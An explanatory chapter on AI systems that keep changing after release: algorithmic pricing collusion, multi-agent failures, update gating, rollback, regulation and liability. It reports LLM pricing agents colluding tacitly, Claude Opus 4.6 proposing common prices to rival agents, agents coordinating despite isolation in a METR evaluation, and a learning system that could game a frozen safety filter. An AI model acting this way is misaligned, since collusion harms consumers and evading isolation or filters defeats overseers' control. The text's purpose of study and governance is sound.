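Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for such effects in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations around 2017, and stations must report every price change. The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they treated a station as an adopter if it suddenly began changing prices more often, in smaller steps, and reacting faster to competitors.

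Stations that adopted the software raised their margins by about 9% on average, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where exactly two stations competed, margins did not change if one adopted the software, but rose by about 28% if both did. The rise did not begin until about a year after adoption.

The pattern is hard to explain by cost savings or better knowledge of customers, since those would also have benefited stations without competitors. A station might have adopted the software because it expected its margins to change. To reduce this problem, the researchers used decisions by the brand's headquarters, which affect many stations at once. The year-long delay suggests that the programs were learning.

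But nobody outside the companies could see the software, so the study can't show that it had learned to punish price cuts. A station that cuts its price gains a day's extra customers if its neighbour takes a day to notice, so a fixed rule that matches any cut within minutes would also discourage cuts by removing almost all of that gain. The German data fit both explanations, and drivers pay more under either.

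### Language models that set prices

The objection about slow learning does not apply to language models, because they come with knowledge of business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano's. In every period, each model received the recent prices and profits, along with notes it had written for itself, and then chose a price. Within 300 periods the models charged well above the competitive price, although their weights never changed.

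The instructions told each model to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Under one version of the instructions, prices came close to the monopoly level. Another version added a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales, and prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. The models mentioned the danger of a price war more often in their notes under the first version. A company could therefore raise or lower prices in its market with a sentence that looks like harmless business advice, and its lawyers might not recognize it as relevant to competition law.

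Both firms in the experiment by Fish and colleagues used GPT-4, which is an old model, and sharing a model may make cooperation easier. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to the other models running vending machines in the same simulation. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. Real companies would probably give more careful instructions, and an explicit offer to fix prices is at least easy to find in the message logs, whereas the firms in the Fish experiment exchanged no messages.

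### Groups of language-model agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. In *miscoordination*, the agents share a goal but fail to achieve it. In *conflict*, their goals differ, and they harm each other or bystanders in pursuing them. In *collusion*, they cooperate when people need them to compete or to check one another. The report also lists seven risk factors, including destabilizing feedback, the structure of the network that connects the agents, and selection pressures that favour some kinds of agent over others.

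The classification is useful because the failures need different remedies. For example, letting the drivers talk to one another would help them spread out, but letting two sellers talk makes it easier for them to fix prices. The classification is little help in judging how common each failure is, and most of the evidence still comes from simulations.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random and asked each to pick a name from a list. The two gained points if they picked the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a single name.

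Some groups strongly tended to agree on particular names, even though a single agent tested alone showed no such preference. An agent may pick two names equally often at first but react differently when a match fails with one than with the other, and many repetitions can turn this slight difference into a convention for the whole group. Developers mostly test agents one at a time, which would not reveal this group preference. A minority that always picked another name could also move the whole group to that name, and with some models the minority could be small.

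Picking a name is harmless, and people often want a group of agents to share a convention, which makes each agent's next choice much easier to predict. But the same process could entrench a bad habit, such as skipping a slow safety check.

Errors and attacks can also spread through a group. Suppose each agent that accepts a false message sends it to five others. If each recipient has a 15% chance of accepting it, one message leads on average to 0.75 more, and the cascade dies out after reaching about four agents. If the chance is 25%, one message leads to 1.25 more, and the cascade can grow until it runs out of new agents. As with the two booksellers, the outcome depends on whether a product, here the number of recipients times the acceptance rate, is above or below 1. A small update to the agents' shared model could raise the acceptance rate from 15% to 25% everywhere at once, although a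 test of a single agent would show only a modest change.

Gu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated rapid growth of this kind in *Agent Smith*. They simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs and stored pictures in memory, and a single manipulated picture given to one agent spread to almost all of them. They had designed the picture for the one model that all the agents used, so a mixed population would probably have been harder to infect. However, Liu and colleagues' test with Moltbook posts suggests that contact between agents doesn't always spread bad behaviour.

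Developers can also try to isolate programs from one another, but this may fail. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents had coordinated during a cybersecurity evaluation even though they were supposed to be isolated.

People often use several agents because interaction can correct mistakes. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If the second and third copy the first one's answer, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and the unanimous result looks more trustworthy than it is. Three copies of the same model may make the same mistakes even if they never interact. A developer who wants agents to correct one another's mistakes therefore has to measure how often they are wrong on the same questions, and again whenever one of them gets a new model.

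## Freezing, gating and limiting change

Measuring again after every change takes time, and the company has to decide what users get in the meantime. It can *freeze* the system, so that it stays the same while people use it. It can *gate* changes, testing each finished version and releasing it only if it passes. Or it can let the system learn in use and *limit* how far the learning may go. Many products mix these policies. For example, a chatbot's weights may change only through gated releases while its memory changes with every conversation.

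### The case for each policy

Users of a frozen system get the version that evaluators tested, and every month of use adds to the evidence about it. Suppose a frozen program handles 10,000 cases without a serious error. Its true error rate is then very probably below 0.03%. If the company had replaced the program after every 1,000 cases, each of the ten versions would have only 1,000 clean cases, enough to show that its error rate is very probably below 0.3%. Freezing also rules out poisoning through user feedback and gives people time to learn where the program fails.

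Gating gives up some of this evidence but keeps most of the benefit of updating if the world changes slowly. Suppose a model loses one percentage point of accuracy a month as its data ages, and each release follows two weeks of testing. With monthly releases, each version is half a point down at release and one and a half points down when it is replaced, for an average loss of one point. A system that learned instantly and perfectly would avoid that one-point loss, and real systems would gain less.

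Learning within limits makes most sense when conditions change faster than anyone can test a new version. Lyft's estimates for Miami rose on New Year's Eve and were back near normal within days, so a version that needed two weeks of testing would have arrived too late. Learning within limits also suits products whose copies each face different conditions. A manufacturer can't fully evaluate each of 10,000 robot arms that wear out in different ways.

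Another advantage of limiting a system's actions is that nobody has to predict what it will learn. If bordeebook's pricing program had been capped at $200, it could not have listed a book about flies for $23 million, whatever price its rival set.

### What regulators allow

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in March 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The paper covers models that developers freeze before approval and excludes models that learn in use. EASA describes it as a first set of objectives and not as definitive guidance, so the exclusion isn't a ban. But manufacturers have no agreed way to get approval for a system that learns in use.

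EASA is developing more formal rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and it planned a second proposal for 2026 (*EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a proposed third version of the concept paper, published that June, and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect drift and declining performance after release, which matters for frozen models too.

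A draft EU annex on AI in medicines manufacturing, released for consultation in July 2025, would prohibit manufacturers from using continuously learning models for critical tasks, meaning those that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would also exclude models that may give different outputs for the same input, including LLMs. Freezing models seems reasonable here, because a factory that may make the same tablet for years has less need to adapt, and one bad change could affect thousands of patients.

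The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has moved from freezing medical algorithms to gating changes to them. It used to approve only "locked" algorithms and review later updates separately (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*). In 2019 it proposed letting companies get approval for future changes in advance. Congress gave this a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

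Under this guidance, a company submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Feng and colleagues discuss ContaCT, a device that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It caught 87% of them and correctly cleared 89% of the other scans. A plan for such a program might allow retraining on more scans as long as neither figure falls on a new test set.

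The FDA approves a procedure before anyone knows what it will produce. Hatherley notes that even showing a learning program the same examples in a different order can substantially change the resulting model. The arrangement's safety therefore depends mostly on the tests in the plan.

The EU AI Act has a similar mechanism for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. These systems need a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial. Providers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, as in the feedback loop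 from the predictive policing example.

The Act permits learning in use, but it isn't obvious how a provider can determine the changes in advance, because nobody can list the future weights of a learning system. A provider can only specify things like the method, the data sources and the lowest acceptable performance, and the Act gives little indication of how precise these specifications have to be.

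These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had come into force and moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Once the duties apply, organizations using a high-risk system must monitor it after release and report serious incidents to the provider, according to the course chapter *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*. The provider must then fix the problem. If it doesn't, authorities can impose a fine, take the system off the market or order a recall.

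### Trying out a new version

Under any of these rules, a company needs practical ways to find out whether a change is safe. Laboratory tests come first, but they contain only the cases that somebody thought of. In *shadow running*, a new version works on real requests without affecting anyone:

1. The old version answers each request as usual.
2. The new version receives a copy of the request, and its answer goes only into a log.
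3. A program compares the two answers and marks the cases where they differ.
4. People check these cases and decide which version was right.

If the answers are yes or no, both versions are right or both are wrong whenever they agree, so only disagreements affect the comparison. In the earlier example with 100 cases, people would have to check only the 12 disagreements to learn that the new version gains seven correct answers and loses five.

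Shadow running can reveal such losses, along with crashes and slow responses, but not how people or other programs would react to the new version, since they never see its output. A chatbot's user, for example, replies to the old version's answer, so the comparison becomes artificial after the first turn. Two pricing programs would look harmless in shadow runs because neither could react to the other's prices. Shadow running also can't reveal a fault that nothing has triggered yet, like the one at Knight.

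A *staged release* gives the new version to only a few real users at first. A company might release it to 1% of them, compare their results with everyone else's for a day or two, and then expand to 10% and beyond. A staged release would probably have stopped the CrowdStrike update at the first stage, because the computers crashed as soon as they received it.

Rare faults can easily go undetected in an early stage of a release. Suppose a service has 5 million sessions a day and a fault occurs in one of every 100,000. A stage covering 1% of sessions then includes 50,000 a day, and the chance of seeing the fault at least once in a day is 39%. After full release, the fault occurs about 50 times a day. Slow effects, such as a user's growing dependence on a flattering chatbot, can also go undetected.

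The early stages of a rollout can also be misleading if users share an environment. If 1% of a city's drivers get a new route planner that sends them all down a quiet street, they save time, but the street jams once everyone has it.

### Alarms, rollback and halts

Alarms are supposed to catch what gets past the release tests. A *drift alarm* can simply go off when a measurement crosses a threshold, but it finds small, lasting changes sooner if it adds up evidence over time. A standard method keeps a running total

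$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - e_0 - k\big)$$

where $e_t$ is this week's error rate, $e_0$ is the normal one and $k$ is a margin that the operator tolerates. Suppose the normal rate is 10%, the margin is 0.5 points and the alarm goes off when the total reaches 3 points. If errors rise to 12%, the total grows by 1.5 points a week and the alarm goes off in the second week. If they rise to 10.4%, the total stays at 0, apart from random variation.

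A smaller margin would catch the smaller rise but would cause more false alarms. If operators compare each version only with the one before it, small losses can add up without setting off an alarm. An alarm also detects changes only in what it measures, so one based on users' ratings might not have gone off after the GPT-4o update.

The usual response to an alarm is *rollback*, or returning to an earlier version. The company needs the old weights, code, prompts and settings, and must know that they still work together. Knight's rollback spread the fault because the old code no longer suited the incoming orders. If an agent stores notes, the company also needs a copy saved before the change, or the old model will keep reading what the new one wrote.

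Even a perfect rollback restores only the software. If the bank whose predictions caused defaults goes back to a model that predicts a 0% default rate, future borrowers get cheaper loans, but those who have already defaulted still have damaged credit records. Their defaults also remain in the data for the next retraining, unless someone removes or reweights them. Similarly, rolling back a trading program doesn't reverse the trades it made, and rolling back a chatbot doesn't undo what people did on its bad advice.

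A *fallback policy* is a simpler method that takes over when the main system misbehaves. It may be a frozen model, a set of fixed rules or a person. Lyft, for example, could fall back on its old matcher. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* describes a narrower version, in which a university makes forecasts by hand for students from non-traditional backgrounds because its program handles them badly.

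A fallback can cope with a fault that nobody understands yet, but only if it works and can handle the load. If staff normally deal with 2% of cases and the program stops, they have 50 times as many cases to deal with. Software kept as a fallback also needs regular testing. Knight's abandoned Power Peg code malfunctioned when it ran again after years without testing.

Markets need a different tool, because one company can't roll back the reactions of all the others. A *trading halt* stops everyone at once, as the five-second halt in the E-mini did in 2010. American exchanges later introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far. A halt breaks a fast loop between programs and gives people time to look at the data, but it can't create buyers. It may also need to cover related markets, because a halt in one market prevents arbitrage with the others.

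### How approved updates can add up to a decline

Gating can fail even if every test works properly. Suppose a company approves an update if it is at most one percentage point less accurate than the current version, which may be a sensible trade for a faster or cheaper program. If the program starts at 90% accuracy and each of twelve updates loses a full point, it ends at 78% without breaking the rule. Drug researchers call the same problem *bio-creep*, which can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

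Feng and colleagues simulated the problem for medical software. They measured *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients that a program detects, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than five points. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update was acceptable on its own, but after two of them both measures were 1.25 points lower.

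The table gives the final sensitivity under four policies. One of the other two simulations used proposals that first improved and then alternately declined and recovered. The other used a model retrained as more data came in.

| Policy | Slow decline | Rise, then ups and downs | Growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
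| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |

Comparing each proposed update only with the last version allowed the slow decline. Comparing only with the first version prevented it, but in the second simulation the program could lose most of an improvement and still pass. Comparing with every approved version worked reasonably well in all three simulations, but its stricter statistical standard makes it slower to accept good updates. When each proposed update was much better than the one before, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under this policy and 77.1% under comparison with the last version only.

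Freezing has very poor results in the last column, but the first model in that simulation had learned from only about 20 patients, and no sensible company would freeze a model that early.

A further simulation is more favourable to freezing. Feng and colleagues let conditions vary so much that a worse update sometimes looked better than the current version, as could happen if a company tested an update to its flu model only in summer. With the strictest comparison, sensitivity ended at 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the frozen version. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the methods for controlling such errors assume all the data come from the same distribution, which is not the case under drift.

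Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic approval with a thorough expert review every couple of years. They also point out that manufacturers have sometimes changed medical products mainly to make comparison harder for competitors or to extend a patent. A regulator therefore can't assume every proposed change is meant to improve the product.

### Reusing the same test

A gate also becomes less reliable if the company uses the same test cases every time. Suppose a developer tries 50 changes that do nothing useful, and each has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

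$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

This problem remains even if the developer tests each change on new patients. Reusing the same patients adds another, because the developer can learn what happens to work on them. Among 100 patients, those with even house numbers may be slightly sicker by coincidence. A model that uses house numbers then does better on this test and worse on everyone else. The developer can end up with such a model without seeing the data, just by keeping changes that pass and trying more like them.

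In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, most of them at the FDA, simulated testing 50 changes to a model on the same 100 cases. The only feedback on each change was whether it had passed. The first model was already the best possible, so every change was bad. With no correction for repeated testing, the procedure approved at least one change 75% of the time. They measured quality by the chance that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. By the end, the test showed an apparent improvement of at least 0.02 on this measure, but the model had on average become 0.025 worse.

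The simulated developer was trying to exploit the test, so honest developers should do better. But a company that updates very often may exploit its test to some degree by accident. If Cursor tested every five-hourly Composer checkpoint on the same tasks, it would use them about 1,750 times a year.

A company can correct for this by making each test harder to pass. The simplest correction is severe because what a developer tries next depends on all the earlier results. In a series of fifteen yes-or-no tests, a test could take place in any of 32,767 different situations. If the company accepts a 10% risk of ever approving a bad change and divides it equally among these situations, each test is allowed a risk of about 0.0003%, so very few good updates would pass.

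Feng and colleagues developed methods that waste less of this allowance. When a change passes, its share of the risk becomes available for later tests, and the methods also account for how similar successive versions are. In a simulation with mostly useful updates, 800 test cases and 15 tests, the standard correction approved an average of two updates, while the best new method approved 5.5. The ranking was the same on real data from intensive care, though the differences were smaller.

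The best method required the developer to describe in advance how it would normally update the model. An FDA change plan already contains much of this information, so planning ahead can help with the statistics as well as with regulation. Otherwise, the obvious remedy is to collect new test cases, which can be slow and expensive in medicine.

### Limits for a system that learns in use

A system that learns all the time has no finished version to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists several possible responses and says that none is fully developed.

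One limit on change is a *drift bound*, a maximum distance between the current system and the one that evaluators tested. Crossing it would trigger a new evaluation. A company could measure this distance by comparing weights, but changes in behaviour are easier to interpret. The company might keep 1,000 fixed requests, regularly put them to a copy of the system with learning switched off, and stop the learning if more than 20 answers change in substance. Using a copy prevents the live system from learning from the test. However, 1,000 requests will miss most rare dangers, and the company also has to treat one changed answer to a request for malware as more serious than 20 changed answers about recipes.

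A second proposal is to keep *update logs*, which record what the system learned from and when. Because many examples affect the same weights, a log alone won't show which one caused an unwanted behavior. But if the company also saves a copy of the weights every week, it can go back to one from before the behavior appeared and repeat the training without a suspicious batch. If the behavior doesn't return, the batch was probably involved. The logs are useful only if somebody reads them, and they may contain private conversations.

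The Oxford essay also suggests keeping the safety behaviour in stable parts, separate from the parts that learn. For CodeBot, a frozen filter could check all code before users see it. The filter can't accidentally forget what it has learned, but the rest of the system still can, and the filter becomes less effective as attackers invent new kinds of malware. If the learning part gets a reward whenever its code passes the filter, it may learn to write harmful code that the filter doesn't recognize.

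Under *continuous certification*, regulators would monitor a system's behaviour as it changes instead of approving it once. Test reports might also state how long their results are likely to hold. Goemans and colleagues likewise see monitoring after release as a possible answer to continual learning, but say that much depends on how companies implement such learning. To stop a system's decline and not just observe it, a regulator with live access would still need tests that find dangerous changes, staff who understand the results and the power to shut the system down quickly.

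For now, limits on actions look more dependable than limits on learning. A cap on spending, a maximum price or a list of forbidden commands works the same way however the model's weights change, provided a separate program enforces it, which was not the case at Knight Capital. Such limits suit systems whose harmful actions are easy to define, but they help much less with a chatbot, whose only action is to write text.

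### Who is liable for what a system learns?

Rahul Matthan, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, argued in a 2026 column in Mint that if these measures fail, liability for the harm should fall mostly on the *deployer*, the organization that puts a learning model to use. He compares the developer to an electricity company, whose liability ends at the customer's meter. He says a hospital or law firm that trains a model on its own data should be strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions it took.

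The deployer chooses the data and the purpose and profits from the result, and liability gives it a reason to be careful. But unlike an electricity supplier, the developer of a learning model decides how its product changes after the customer gets it. A hospital that deploys the model can't inspect the weights or redesign the learning method, so strict liability would make it pay for some faults that only the developer could have prevented.

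Matthan partly allows for this, because developers would first have to build safeguards that survive continued learning. But nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, so developers would remain liable for the foreseeable future if they had to meet this condition in full. If a reasonable attempt were enough, their liability would largely depend on what courts considered reasonable.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive puts more of the burden on manufacturers. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from a software update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send updates to a product generally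 counts as controlling it.

Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale. The directive's introductory text adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The maker of a learning system therefore can't rely only on arguing that the system was safe when it was sold.

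Deployers can become liable too. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into use takes on the manufacturer's liability. Under the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that retrains a diagnostic program in a way the provider never authorized could take on both. Responsibility is less clear if the provider invites hospitals to train the program and one of them uses poor data, because the provider agreed to the training but didn't choose the data.

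To settle such a case, a court would need to know whether the fault came from the original training, later learning or both, which will often be hard to establish, according to the Oxford essay. Update logs would help, and manufacturers have a legal reason to keep them. Under the directive, a court can presume a product defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the injured person to prove.

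The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It wouldn't cover trading losses like Knight's or the higher prices drivers pay when petrol stations' pricing programs stop competing.
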